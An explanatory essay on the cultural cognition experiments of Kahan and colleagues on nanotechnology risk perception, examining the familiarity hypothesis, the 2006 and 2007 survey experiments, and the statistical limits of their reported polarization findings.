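# Does balanced information divide the public? The cultural cognition experiments on nanotechnology and what they imply for messages about AI catastrophe

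## Cultural values, risk and early opinion on nanotechnology, up to 2006

Cultural cognition is the tendency to form beliefs about risks and benefits that fit one's values about how society should work. Between 2006 and 2008, Dan Kahan of Yale Law School and several colleagues used nanotechnology to study whether people with different values come to agree about a new technology when they learn the same facts about it. Anyone who wants to tell the public what experts think about a catastrophe from artificial intelligence now faces the same question.

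### Nanotechnology and the American public

Nanotechnology means measuring and making things on the scale of atoms and molecules. A nanometer is a billionth of a meter, and materials made at that scale often have physical, chemical and biological properties that they lack at normal size. Companies were already selling products made with nanotechnology in 2005. Flagg (2005) listed tennis rackets, ski wax, sunscreen and foot warmers in *Nanotechnology and the Public*, a review of 20 studies for a network of science museums. Most of the public had little idea what "nanotechnology" meant. In one of the reviewed studies, some people thought "nano" was Spanish or a name for a grandmother.

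In August 2006 the polling firm Peter D. Hart Research Associates telephoned 1,014 American adults for the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, a program at the Woodrow Wilson International Center for Scholars. The Project's *Public Awareness of Nano Grows* (2006) reported that 42% had heard nothing about nanotechnology and 10% had heard a lot. *Affect, Values, and Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, by Kahan, Slovic and colleagues, reported even less awareness in a national online survey four months later: 53% had heard nothing and another 28% just a little. In the 2006 General Social Survey, 83% of the quarter of respondents who knew least about science had heard nothing of nanotechnology, compared with 18% of the quarter who knew most, according to *Science and Engineering Indicators* (2008).

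People took positions on nanotechnology even when they knew little about it. In December 2006 Berkeley, California, became the first governmental body in the United States to regulate nanotechnology, by requiring facilities to tell the city how they handle nanoparticles safely. Kahan and colleagues open their paper with this case because the officials knew so little. The city's hazardous waste director had never heard of nanotechnology until the University of California proposed to build a laboratory for it, and began the inquiry by asking what a nanoparticle was. Officials chose precaution even though the city's environmental commission conceded that scientists had only begun to understand the health effects.

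### Why values might shape beliefs about danger

Kahan turned to anthropology to explain how people could form opinions about a technology before they knew much about it. In *Risk and Culture* (1982), the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that communities select which dangers to worry about in ways that support their preferred way of life. On this view, an argument about a chemical plant is partly about who should have power over whom. Karl Dake brought the theory into survey research. In *Orienting Dispositions in the Perception of Risk* (1991), he treated worldviews as dispositions that shape an individual's judgments of risk, so researchers could look for them in each respondent's answers.

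Kahan and colleagues adapted Douglas's scheme into two scales. Hierarchy-egalitarianism measures whether a person prefers a society that distributes resources, opportunities and duties along fixed lines of gender, race or class, or one that disregards them. Individualism-communitarianism measures whether a person wants individuals to look after their own flourishing without interference, or wants the community to secure everyone's basic needs and put collective interests first.

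Respondents' positions on the scales depend on how strongly they agree or disagree, on four levels, with statements that Braman, Kahan and colleagues (2008) print in *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*. Agreeing that "we have gone too far in pushing equal rights in this country" moves a person toward the hierarchical end, and agreeing that "our society would be better off if the distribution of wealth was more equal" moves them toward the egalitarian end. On the other scale, an individualist statement is "the government interferes far too much in our everyday lives," and a communitarian one is "it's society's responsibility to make sure everyone's basic needs are met." Braman and colleagues give the scales 12 and 18 items, although their appendix prints 13 and 16. Answers within each scale were fairly consistent, with a Cronbach's alpha (a standard index of consistency with a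 maximum of 1) of .81 for hierarchy and .83 for individualism.

To sort respondents into types, the researchers split each scale at its median, the score that divides the sample in half. The two splits produce four types: hierarchical individualists, hierarchical communitarians, egalitarian individualists and egalitarian communitarians. The labels show only where a person stands relative to the other respondents. Half of any sample will count as hierarchical, however egalitarian the country may be, and two people with almost identical answers can fall on opposite sides of a median.

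The theory predicts who will fear a new industrial technology. Individualists value markets, and admitting that an industry is dangerous would give the government a reason to restrain it, so they tend to dismiss the danger. Hierarchs also tend to dismiss it, but because they associate environmental warnings with attacks on the people who run companies and governments. Egalitarians resent commerce as a source of inequality, so they readily believe it also does physical harm. Communitarians see business as a symbol of unrestrained self-interest and are also ready to believe the warnings. Hierarchical individualists therefore have two reasons to doubt a technological risk, egalitarian communitarians have two reasons to believe in it, and the mixed types have one of each. This is why researchers in this tradition mostly compare the first two groups.

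These differences do not mean that one type is more timid than another. Hierarchs and individualists fear disrupted markets and intrusive restrictions on handguns, and egalitarians and communitarians dismiss those fears. The alliances change over the dangers of social deviance, with hierarchs and communitarians on one side and egalitarians and individualists on the other.

Kahan and Rejeski (2009), in *Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication*, write that people more readily believe that conduct benefits society when they admire it than when they find it repugnant. Kahan, Slovic and colleagues add that people prefer to get their information about danger from those who share their idea of a good life, and that they are reluctant to adopt a belief that might lose them the support of such people.

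Many of the statements on the worldview scales could appear in an ordinary political poll about welfare or civil rights, so a person's score must overlap a good deal with left-right politics. Kahan and colleagues accept that party affiliation correlates with the worldviews, though imperfectly. A division between cultural types could therefore be partly a division between parties.

### Reading the same evidence in different ways

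Kahan and colleagues expected values to keep shaping people's opinions beyond a first impression, even after they learned the facts. For this they relied on a death penalty experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper. *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979) proposed that people with strong opinions accept confirming evidence at face value but examine contrary evidence critically, a tendency called biased assimilation. If two opposed camps both do this, mixed evidence could leave them further apart.

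Guess and Coppock (2020), who later repeated the experiment, describe the procedure. The original researchers surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and picked 48 with firm and consistent views, half for capital punishment and half against. Every student then read about two studies that the researchers had invented, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other finding that it does not. One study used a comparison over time and the other a comparison between places. The researchers varied which method went with which finding, so that neither conclusion always had the better method behind it.

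For each study, the students first saw a card with only the result and said, on a scale from −8 to 8, how far it had changed their minds. They then read another card that described the method and some criticisms of it. They rated how well the researchers had done the study and how convincing it was, explained their ratings in writing, and reported again how far their views had changed.

On average, supporters of the death penalty rated the quality of the study that found deterrence at 1.5 and that of the study that found none at −1.6. Opponents rated both negatively, but gave the study that found deterrence a much lower score, −2.1 compared with −0.3. After reading both studies, supporters reported that they had moved 1.5 points further in favor of the death penalty, and opponents that they had moved 1.7 points further against it.

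The result cards alone, by contrast, moved both camps in the direction of the evidence they had just seen. A finding of deterrence moved supporters 1.3 points and opponents 0.4 points toward the death penalty, and a finding of no deterrence moved them 0.7 and 0.9 points away from it. They diverged only after reading about methods and criticisms, presumably because these gave each side something to object to. Guess and Coppock also object that the design had no control group.

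Lord and colleagues chose students who already held strong opinions on the issue in question, whereas most Americans in 2006 had no opinion of nanotechnology to defend. Kahan and colleagues proposed that cultural values would bias how people read the evidence, as prior opinions had in the Stanford study. A hierarchical individualist who had never heard of nanoparticles would still have a general attitude toward industry and its critics, and would interpret a paragraph about risks and benefits accordingly. This hypothesis is bolder than the original because it requires a general outlook to bias people's judgment of a subject they have only just encountered.

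### The familiarity hypothesis

Many people who studied opinion on nanotechnology expected support for it to grow as the public learned about it. This is called the familiarity hypothesis. Kahan, Braman, Slovic and colleagues (2008), who set out to test it in *Cultural Cognition of the Risks and Benefits of Nanotechnology*, trace the hypothesis to opinion polls. In those polls, few people claimed to know much about nanotechnology, and those who did were far more likely than others to think that its benefits outweighed its risks.

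Michael Cobb and Jane Macoubrie ran the first nationally representative American poll of opinion on nanotechnology, questioning 1,536 adults by telephone in 2004. According to Flagg, about four in ten expected the benefits to outweigh the risks, and another four in ten expected the two to be equal. Respondents leaned more toward benefits if they were more familiar with nanotechnology, white, better educated, or more confident that science can overcome problems.

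In the Hart poll of August 2006, too, people who had heard more about nanotechnology were more likely to expect its benefits to outweigh its risks. Before hearing any description of it, 15% of adults expected net benefits, 7% expected net risks and 35% expected the two to be about equal, according to the corrected figures in Peter D. Hart Research Associates' *Awareness Of And Attitudes Toward Nanotechnology And Federal Regulatory Agencies* (2007). (The firm had at first transposed the 7% and the 35%, so early accounts of the poll describe a public much more afraid than it was.) Among those who had heard a lot, 46% expected net benefits. The firm repeated the poll in August 2007 and published the share expecting net benefits at every level of familiarity: 51% of those who had heard a lot, 42% of those who had heard some, 17% of those who had heard just a little and 3% of those who had heard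 nothing. Much of that difference reflects uncertainty, though, because three-quarters of those who had heard nothing said they were not sure. The few of them with a definite view split about evenly.

In December 2006, Steven Currall and colleagues wrote that research had already shown attitudes becoming more positive as people learn more, in a passage the Foresight Institute reprinted in *Public still sensible about nanotechnology*. One of those colleagues, Neal Lane of Rice University, wanted academic bodies to set up clearinghouses for the latest findings on both risks and benefits. In the university's release *Consumers neutral on risks, benefits of nano* (2006), he predicted that prompt and thorough information of that kind would make a polarized public debate less likely.

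Some direct evidence supported the forecast. *Informed Public Perceptions of Nanotechnology and Trust in Government* (Macoubrie, 2005) reported on 12 discussion groups in three American cities. According to Flagg, 16% of participants expected benefits to exceed risks before reading a few pages of background, and 41% did afterward.

The Hart polls suggest otherwise. In 2006 the interviewers also read people a balanced text, which gave possible benefits and risks comparable space and took no side, and then asked the question again. The share expecting net benefits rose from 15% to 26%, and the share expecting net risks also rose by 11 points, from 7% to 18%. Among people who had previously heard nothing, the group the hypothesis is about, expectations of net benefit rose from 3% to 16% and expectations of net risk from 4% to 23%. After hearing the text, more of them formed unfavorable opinions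 than favorable ones. In a 2004 telephone survey of 706 adults, Dietram Scheufele and Bruce Lewenstein had also found reason to doubt the hypothesis. Flagg reports that once they controlled for demographic and background differences, knowledge of nanotechnology no longer predicted support for it.

The deeper problem is self-selection. Few people knew about nanotechnology in 2006, and those who did had probably sought out information about it. Whatever made them curious about a new technology may also have inclined them to like it. If so, we can't infer from the enthusiasm of the informed fifth of the public how the other four-fifths will react once they learn about nanotechnology.

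The December 2006 survey by Braman and colleagues gives good reason to suspect this. People familiar with nanotechnology were also less worried than others about unrelated things, including nuclear power, private gun ownership, pornography, gay marriage and mad cow disease. Reading about nanotechnology could not plausibly have reduced their fear of mad cow disease, so some other trait must explain the general lack of worry. That trait could also explain both their interest in nanotechnology and their good opinion of it. Kahan and Rejeski point to values, since familiarity with nanotechnology went together with individualistic and hierarchical views. Learning might still have had some effect of its own, but a poll that only compares people who know about nanotechnology with those who don't cannot isolate it.

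### How an experiment measures division

An experiment avoids the problem because the researcher, not the respondent, decides who receives the information. In a between-subjects design, researchers randomly divide a sample into two groups, give the text to one group and ask both the same question. The two groups have about the same share of curious people, so a difference in their answers reflects the effect of the text.

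Hart's interviewers had instead used a within-subjects design, questioning the same people before and after the text. Kahan and colleagues avoided this because people who hear the same question again just after listening to new information may change their answer to seem open-minded. In a between-subjects experiment, each person answers each question only once, so the researcher can compare group averages but cannot observe any individual changing their mind.

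In an invented example, respondents rate a technology on a four-point scale, where 1 means its risks greatly outweigh its benefits and 4 means its benefits greatly outweigh its risks.

| Average answer (invented numbers) | Read nothing | Read the text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.7 | 2.9 | +0.2 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.6 | 2.4 | −0.2 |
| Gap between the two types | 0.1 | 0.5 | +0.4 |

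The gap in each column is the average for hierarchical individualists minus the average for egalitarian communitarians. The change in the gap is the informed gap minus the uninformed gap: (2.9 − 2.4) − (2.7 − 2.6) = 0.4. In these experiments, polarization means that the gap is larger among people who read the text than among people who did not. If both averages had instead risen by 0.2, the gap would have stayed at 0.1 and there would have been no polarization.

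If the two types are equally numerous, the overall average is 2.65 in both columns. A researcher who looked only at that average would conclude that the text had no effect.

The subtraction needs care when the groups change places. Suppose the hierarchical individualists had started 0.1 *below* the egalitarian communitarians and finished 0.5 above them. The change in the gap would then be 0.6, which is how far the groups moved relative to each other. But they would have ended up only 0.4 further apart, because the distance between them would have grown from 0.1 to 0.5.

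The change in the gap is also noisy because it combines four averages, each with its own sampling error. If each average has a standard error of 0.05, the change in the gap has a standard error of 0.10. An experiment large enough to reliably detect a shift in overall public opinion may therefore be too small to detect a division between types.

The familiarity hypothesis predicts higher scores among people who read the text, particularly those who knew nothing beforehand. Cultural cognition predicts a wider gap between the cultural types. Kahan and colleagues tested these competing predictions in December 2006 and reported the wider gap.

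## The December 2006 experiment with two balanced paragraphs

Between December 14 and 28, 2006, 1,862 American adults gave their opinion of nanotechnology in an online survey. About 350 of them had just read two short paragraphs on its benefits and risks. Kahan and colleagues found that these readers were, on average, neither more nor less favorable than everyone else. But the hierarchical individualists among them were more favorable than the egalitarian communitarians, while the two types hardly differed among people who had not read the paragraphs.

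The researchers reported these data in a 2007 working paper, a 2008 working paper, and a short article in *Nature Nanotechnology*, published online in December 2008 and in print in 2009. The averages below come from the 2007 paper, which has the fullest tables.

### What the subjects read

The subjects belonged to a panel of about 40,000 people that the polling firm Knowledge Networks ran. Members answered three or four surveys a month in exchange for internet access and other compensation. Kahan and colleagues weighted the sample to resemble the national population. This survey had about 50 questions and took ten minutes.

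Everyone read a short definition of nanotechnology, because the researchers thought people who had never heard of it would otherwise feel it was inappropriate to give an opinion, even if they had one. About 1,500 people read only the definition. The other 350 or so also read a paragraph on benefits and one on risks, in random order, both adapted from the 2006 Hart poll.

The paragraph on benefits mostly described products: food containers that kill bacteria, clothing that resists stains, better sports equipment, smaller and faster computers, and more effective sunscreen. It then mentioned new treatments for disease, a cleaner environment, stronger national security, and cheaper energy.

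The paragraph on risks began with the caveat that research on them was not conclusive. It then described how the properties that make nanomaterials useful might also make them harmful, and how some nanomaterials might injure people who breathe them in or damage the environment. The last concern was that invisible monitoring devices could threaten national security and personal privacy.

The paragraphs are about the same length, and neither draws an overall conclusion. Their tone is less balanced, because the benefits include several concrete products while the risks are all described as possibilities. Neither paragraph mentions a company, a regulator, a political party or a scientist, so readers had to supply any cultural meaning themselves.

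Subjects then chose one of four answers: the risks will greatly outweigh the benefits, the risks will slightly outweigh the benefits, the benefits will slightly outweigh the risks, or the benefits will greatly outweigh the risks. Kahan and colleagues scored these from 1 to 4, so an average above 2.5 leans toward benefits. Subjects who were unsure were told to skip the question. The researchers counted them as "not sure" and left them out of the averages.

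### First impressions and feeling

Among people who read only the definition, 53% expected net benefits, 36% expected net risks and 11% were not sure. Four-fifths of this group had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology beforehand. Far more people were unsure in the Hart poll, and Kahan and colleagues attribute this difference mainly to their definition. The answer scale must have contributed too, because Hart's respondents could say that risks and benefits would be about equal, and a third of them did, while this survey had no neutral answer.

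Values made little difference at this stage. Hierarchical individualists averaged 2.65 and egalitarian communitarians 2.73, a small gap in the opposite direction to the one the theory predicts. Republicans and Democrats both averaged 2.66.

The best predictor of a person's opinion was how nanotechnology made them feel, on a five-point scale from "very bad" to "very good." Kahan and colleagues found this with a regression, which estimates how much each characteristic contributes when the others are held constant. They began with sex, race, age, education, income, politics, trust in government, the two worldview scales, worry about nuclear power and global warming, and prior knowledge of nanotechnology. Together these explained 18% of the variation in people's answers. Adding feeling raised the figure to 29%, an increase of 11 percentage points, whereas prior knowledge uniquely explained about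 3 points in the same model.

Paul Slovic, one of the researchers, had long argued that people judge a danger by their emotional reaction when they lack the time or information to weigh it. On this account, a person who likes the sound of nanotechnology concludes that its benefits are large and its risks small. That would explain why Currall and colleagues had found that people who rated its benefits higher tended to rate its risks lower. The researchers guessed that the word "technology" alone might produce this emotional reaction in people who knew nothing else about nanotechnology.

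But the regression can't show that the feeling came first. Someone who has decided that the benefits of nanotechnology greatly outweigh its risks will naturally say that it makes them feel good. The two questions are nearly the same, and the experiment didn't manipulate feelings independently of beliefs. Kahan and colleagues also had limited success in explaining where the feelings came from. People worried about nuclear power and global warming felt worse about nanotechnology, as expected, but so did more hierarchical people, contrary to the prediction. All the characteristics together explained only 17% of the variation in feeling.

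### What the two paragraphs changed

The table gives the average opinion in each group, with and without the two paragraphs.

| Group | Definition only | Definition and paragraphs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 | −0.01 |
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 | +0.16 |
| Egalitarian individualists | 2.56 | 2.60 | +0.04 |
| Hierarchical communitarians | 2.63 | 2.47 | −0.16 |
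| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 | −0.16 |
| Conservatives | 2.66 | 2.71 | +0.05 |
| Liberals | 2.78 | 2.62 | −0.16 |
| Republicans | 2.66 | 2.74 | +0.08 |
| Democrats | 2.66 | 2.62 | −0.04 |
| Whites | 2.67 | 2.76 | +0.09 |
| African Americans | 2.32 | 2.02 | −0.30 |

The change in the gap between hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians is (2.81 − 2.57) − (2.65 − 2.73) = 0.24 + 0.08 = 0.32. The next table gives the same calculation for the pairs that Kahan and colleagues compared on culture, politics, race or sex, omitting a few that overlap with those shown. The last column is the p-value, the probability of a change at least this large in the predicted direction if the text had no effect on the gap.

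| Pair (first group minus second) | Gap without text | Gap with text | Change in gap | p (one-tailed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical individualists, egalitarian communitarians | −0.08 | +0.24 | +0.32 | .05 or less |
| Individualists, communitarians | −0.08 | +0.19 | +0.27 | .05 or less |
| Hierarchs, egalitarians | −0.03 | +0.14 | +0.17 | .10 or less |
| Conservatives, liberals | −0.12 | +0.09 | +0.21 | .05 or less |
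| Republicans, Democrats | 0.00 | +0.12 | +0.12 | .11 |
| Whites, African Americans | +0.35 | +0.74 | +0.39 | .05 or less |
| Men, women | +0.31 | +0.46 | +0.15 | .11 |
| White men, white women | +0.39 | +0.33 | −0.06 | .34 |

Kahan and colleagues describe their prediction about culture as strongly confirmed. The main result does fit the prediction, because the cultural types that the theory sets furthest apart moved in opposite directions after reading the same text. This split was not visible in the average for the whole sample.

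But part of the 0.32 comes from the types trading places, and they ended up only 0.16 further apart than they began. Liberals and conservatives also traded places, and the gap between them shrank slightly, from 0.12 to 0.09. Kahan and colleagues call this polarization because each group moved in the expected direction, but liberals and conservatives did not polarize in the ordinary sense of moving further apart.

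The mixed types fit the theory less well. Hierarchical communitarians should fall somewhere in the middle, but their views became less favorable by as much as those of egalitarian communitarians, and they finished with the lowest average of the four types. The researchers conclude that people need to be both hierarchical and individualistic to respond favorably to this kind of information. It would be about as reasonable to conclude that communitarians disliked what they read and that hierarchy made little difference to their response.

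The paragraph on risks mentioned invisible surveillance devices, which individualists could easily have objected to because they resent interference in their lives. On average they still moved toward benefits, which fits the idea that they were responding to the general character of the technology. The experiment included no question that would show whether they noticed the devices.

The results fit the theory better on race than on sex. African Americans were less favorable toward nanotechnology than whites without the text, and much less favorable with it. The gap between men and women also appeared to widen with the text, but among whites alone it shrank a little. Kahan and colleagues had predicted it would grow and say they were surprised.

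Kahan and colleagues interpret the overall pattern as evidence against two familiar accounts of how people judge danger. The first is that people rationally weigh costs and benefits. This could explain why people with different values want different amounts of protection, but not why they draw different factual conclusions from the same text. The second is that people are prone to error, but that gives no obvious reason for egalitarians and hierarchs to make opposite errors. Kahan and colleagues propose instead that people consider what a position on a risk would imply about how society should be organized, and adopt the position that best expresses their identity.

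Biased assimilation is an inference from the averages in this experiment because, unlike the students in the death penalty experiment, the participants did not rate what they read. Later researchers have offered explanations of such divergence that don't involve bias.

### How much the small sample can support

Kahan and colleagues made the uninformed group large so they could analyze first impressions in detail, and expected 350 informed people to be enough to detect polarization. They didn't publish the sizes of the cultural types or the standard deviations, so we can only estimate the sampling error roughly.

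We can estimate the size of each group from the averages. Hierarchs who read the text averaged 2.72. They are a mixture of hierarchical individualists, who averaged 2.81, and hierarchical communitarians, who averaged 2.47, so about three-quarters of them must have been hierarchical individualists. The same calculation for the other groups gives fractions closer to two-thirds. Since hierarchs are half the sample, hierarchical individualists make up about a third of it, and so do egalitarian communitarians. About 500 people of each of these two types read only the definition, and about 117 of each read the text.

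Now assume that individual answers have a standard deviation of 1 point, which is plausible on a four-point scale. The standard error of an average is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of people. For the change in the gap, the four squared errors add up:

√(1/500 + 1/500 + 1/117 + 1/117) ≈ 0.145

Roughly doubling this standard error gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.04 to 0.60 around the estimate of 0.32. The assumed standard deviation seems about right, because the same method gives p = .10 for the change in the gap between men and women, close to the published .11.

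So the data are compatible with anything from almost no division to a large one. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the two small groups who read the text. The gap between them was 0.24, with an interval from about −0.02 to 0.50, so their answers alone do not quite rule out that the two types agreed.

With a standard error of this size, a change in the gap had to reach about 0.24 to pass the researchers' test at the 5% level. If the true change had been 0.16, the experiment would have missed it about seven times in ten, and any significant result would have overestimated it by at least half. Significant results from small experiments tend to be overestimates for this reason, and 0.32 may well be one.

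The researchers used one-tailed tests, which count only a change in the predicted direction and so halve the p-value of the more usual two-tailed test. They justify this by saying that they had predicted the directions in advance, which is a reasonable argument. The main comparison would probably pass a two-tailed test anyway, with a p-value of about .03 on the assumptions above. The comparison of hierarchs with egalitarians would not, because it meets only a .10 threshold on a one-tailed test, which is equivalent to .20 on a two-tailed test.

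Another problem is that the 2007 paper reports at least a dozen comparisons and counts eight as significant, without correcting for the greater chance of a false positive when making so many. The eight are not independent confirmations either. Many egalitarians are also liberals, for instance, and three of the eight comparisons involve the same African American subjects. There were only about 35 of these subjects if African Americans were as common among people who read the text as in the whole sample. The best defense of the main result is that researchers had chosen to focus on hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians on the basis of theory, before anyone collected the data.

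Kahan and colleagues also misinterpret the p-value for the difference between the parties. Republicans and Democrats moved apart by 0.12, with a p-value of .11, and the researchers write that there is therefore an 89% likelihood that the effect is real. But a p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least this large if there were no effect. The probability that the effect is real also depends on how plausible it was beforehand and how likely the experiment was to detect it.

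### People who had been unsure

The text made people more willing to answer: 5% of those who read it were not sure, compared with 11% of those who didn't. The averages leave out people who were not sure, so the informed group's averages include some people whose counterparts in the other group are missing. The two groups' averages could therefore differ even if the text didn't change anyone's existing opinion.

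If egalitarian communitarians followed the overall pattern, 89 out of 100 would answer without the text and 95 with it. If the original 89 kept their average of 2.73 and the six newcomers all said that the risks slightly outweigh the benefits, the average would fall to 2.68. If all six chose the most negative answer, it would fall to 2.62. The actual average was 2.57, so newcomers can't account for the whole drop unless the share of unsure people fell much more among egalitarian communitarians than in the sample as a whole.

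Newcomers could still account for some of the division. If egalitarian communitarian newcomers leaned slightly toward risk and hierarchical individualist newcomers slightly toward benefit, they would produce about a fifth of the 0.32 change. Smiley Smith and colleagues found a similar pattern in the before-and-after answers to the 2006 Hart poll. According to the review *Current research on public perceptions of nanotechnology*, men, Republicans and people with more than a high school education were more likely than others to switch from having no view to expecting net benefits.

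The 2006 experiment doesn't show whether people formed new opinions or changed existing ones, which would matter to someone deciding how to introduce a new technology to the public. Nobody answered both before and after reading the paragraphs, so the average shift of 0.16 among hierarchical individualists could mean that one in six moved up a single step on the scale, or that many moved up and somewhat fewer moved down.

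### Why familiar people approved

The experiment gives evidence against the familiarity hypothesis, which holds that learning about nanotechnology produces approval. Without the text, people who had heard "some" about nanotechnology averaged 3.18, those who had heard "a lot" averaged 3.33, and those who had heard little or nothing averaged 2.51. If the hypothesis were right, reading the two paragraphs should have raised the last group's average, but it was 2.50 with the text.

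This result is much less uncertain than the one about cultural types, because most of the sample was unfamiliar with nanotechnology. Assuming the same standard deviation, the text's effect on these people could have been anywhere from about −0.14 to +0.12, but closing the gap would have required a rise of at least 0.67. The gap did narrow slightly, but only because, among people who already knew about nanotechnology, those who read the text were less favorable than those who didn't. That difference could easily be chance.

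Partly because familiar people also worried less about unrelated dangers, Braman and colleagues argue in the 2008 working paper that the link between familiarity and approval is spurious, meaning that something else causes both. (Readers who check that paper should know that it reverses the figures for familiar people at one point in the text, and swaps the labels "familiar" and "not familiar" in its table of averages.)

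To find the hidden cause, they looked at who had heard of nanotechnology. Women and African Americans reported less familiarity, and educated people and individualists reported more. Their model predicts that 10% of African Americans who are otherwise average would have heard "some" or "a lot" about it, compared with 63% of strongly individualistic white men with doctorates. Hierarchy on its own went with less familiarity, which didn't fit the expectation that hierarchs like technology. But the effect of individualism depended on how hierarchical a person was. *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*, a later handbook chapter by Kahan, presents a simulation in which moving from the communitarian extreme to the individualist extreme raises a hierarch's chance of being familiar with nanotechnology by almost 20 percentage points but makes little difference for an egalitarian.

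Braman and colleagues therefore suggest that hierarchical and individualistic values lead people both to read about nanotechnology and to approve of it. This explanation is less convincing than their doubts about the polls. If values, sex and education explained the link between familiarity and approval, controlling for them should have mostly removed it. The 2007 regression controlled for them, and prior knowledge was still by far the strongest predictor of approval until feeling was added to the model. The worldview scales predicted almost nothing. Some other trait must explain most of the link. Enthusiasm for technology is the obvious candidate, and Kahan more or less says so in Pew Charitable Trusts' *Nanotechnology* (2008), a press release for the article, where he remarks that people excited by technology tend to learn about new kinds before others do. Such enthusiasm may be common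 among hierarchical individualists, but it isn't the same as a view about how society should distribute power and wealth.

A minute's reading is also a weak test of what learning can do. People who have heard "a lot" about nanotechnology may have followed it for years and may know which worries proved unfounded. The experiment shows that two balanced paragraphs do not make uninformed people resemble informed ones. A course or a good documentary might have a different effect.

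### How the gap became 86% and 23%

The journal article, *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology*, reported no support for the familiarity hypothesis and strong evidence for cultural cognition. Without the balanced information, 61% of both hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians thought the benefits outweighed the risks. After reading it, 86% of hierarchical individualists thought so, compared with 23% of egalitarian communitarians. People who cite the article often quote the 86% and 23% figures, and Kahan himself repeats them in *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*, citing the article.

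The 23% can't be the share of egalitarian communitarians who expected net benefits, although these figures look like poll results. Their average with the text was 2.57, which requires at least 28.5% of them to have expected net benefits. Even that minimum assumes that everyone who expected net benefits chose 4 and everyone else chose 2. If people chose the extreme answers about as often with the text as without it, the real share was nearer to half.

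According to the caption of Kahan's graph, the numbers are predictions from a logistic regression, a statistical model that estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, in this case whether a person expects net benefits. Kahan and his coauthors fitted the model to everyone's answers, using prior familiarity, exposure to the text and scores on the worldview scales as predictors. They then used it to simulate how a hierarchical individualist and an egalitarian communitarian of average or near-average familiarity would respond.

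Such predictions can be much further apart than the averages for real groups, because the analyst running a simulation can choose scores far from the middle. In the table of averages, the hierarchical individualists include everyone on the relevant side of both medians, even people who barely qualify. The caption doesn't specify which scores Kahan used, but the model's arithmetic suggests that they would matter a lot.

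A logistic regression works with odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A probability of 61% corresponds to odds of about 1.6 to 1. In an invented example, reading the text doubles the odds for someone moderately hierarchical and individualistic, which raises their probability of expecting net benefits from 61% to 76%. For someone twice as far from the middle, the model doubles the odds again, to about 6.3 to 1, and the probability becomes 86%. Both predictions come from the same data and differ only in how extreme the person is.

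A model that uses the full worldview scales can detect a pattern that a median split obscures, because the split ignores the difference between a mild hierarch and a strong one. Controlling for familiarity also makes sense when hierarchical individualists are more likely to have heard of nanotechnology. But the model's predictions for people with extreme worldviews depend heavily on the assumption that the pattern continues in the same way to the ends of the scales, and few of the experiment's 350 informed subjects are there to test it. The figures of 86% and 23% are best read as the model's estimates for people with strong and consistent worldviews, not as descriptions of a third of the public on each side.

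Accounts for the general public left out this distinction. Pew Charitable Trusts reported that people with egalitarian or communitarian values who read the balanced information tended to see risks as outweighing benefits. In the raw data, egalitarians who read it averaged 2.58 and communitarians 2.54. Both groups were less favorable than those who had read only the definition, but still leaned very slightly toward benefits.

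The researchers expected the division to grow outside the laboratory, where people choose their own sources and usually pick ones that suit their views. In the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies' *Survey Finds Emotional Reactions to Nanotechnology*, John Gastil, one of the team, said it was fair to anticipate that nanotechnology might divide Americans as nuclear power and climate change had. Kahan and colleagues did not think this was inevitable. They believed the right presentation could let people with different values accept the same facts, and they planned further experiments on how to talk about nanotechnology without dividing people.

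## The 2007 and 2008 experiments: changing the speaker and the example

Between June and August 2007, Braman, Kahan and colleagues ran the follow-up to the 2006 experiment with about 1,600 adults from the same Knowledge Networks panel. They tested whether opposed arguments about nanotechnology would divide people again, and whether the division depended on who made the arguments (*Biased Assimilation, Polarization, and Cultural Credibility*, 2008). In April 2008 the team ran a third experiment, placing one balanced text inside four different news stories.

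### Opposed arguments without speakers

The first stage of the 2007 experiment involved about 800 people. Half read only a definition of nanotechnology. The other half also read two short arguments that reused most of the facts from the 2006 paragraphs. One combined a list of the benefits with a warning that society would suffer if strict regulation discouraged companies from investing. The other combined a list of the possible dangers with the claim that it was common sense to hold back commercial products until researchers had investigated them.

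Everyone then rated their agreement with seven statements on a six-point scale. The researchers combined the answers so that a higher score means more concern about risk, the reverse of their 2006 scale. Three statements are about the size of the benefits and risks. The other four are about policy, such as whether the government should prohibit commercial development until someone has studied how to control the risks. An individualist who dislikes all regulation could therefore get a low score without having any particular belief about nanoparticles. But individualists and communitarians who read only the definition had almost the same average score, so their general attitudes to regulation can't have mattered much until people read arguments about it.

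The arguments hardly changed the overall average, which was 3.64 without them and 3.66 with them. The table shows the gaps between pairs of groups. A positive gap means the first group was more worried.

| Pair (first group minus second) | Gap with definition only | Gap with arguments | Published change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communitarians, individualists | −0.03 | +0.19 | +0.22 |
| Egalitarians, hierarchs | 0.00 | +0.06 | +0.06 |
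| Liberals, conservatives | −0.17 | −0.17 | −0.01 |
| Democrats, Republicans | −0.07 | +0.05 | +0.13 |
| Women, men | +0.24 | +0.41 | +0.17 |
| Nonwhites, whites | −0.01 | +0.26 | +0.27 |
| More and less afraid of environmental risks | +0.22 | +0.41 | +0.19 |
| Less and more knowledgeable about nanotechnology | +0.32 | +0.91 | +0.59 |

(Some changes differ by 0.01 from the subtraction because of rounding.)

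This only partly repeats the first result. Individualists and communitarians moved apart by 0.22, as the theory predicts. Hierarchs and egalitarians moved apart by only 0.06, which was not statistically significant. Liberals and conservatives did not move apart at all. Braman and colleagues write that a gulf emerged between them too, but their own table shows that conservatives were more worried than liberals by the same amount in both conditions. They also don't report the comparison between hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians, which was their main result in 2006.

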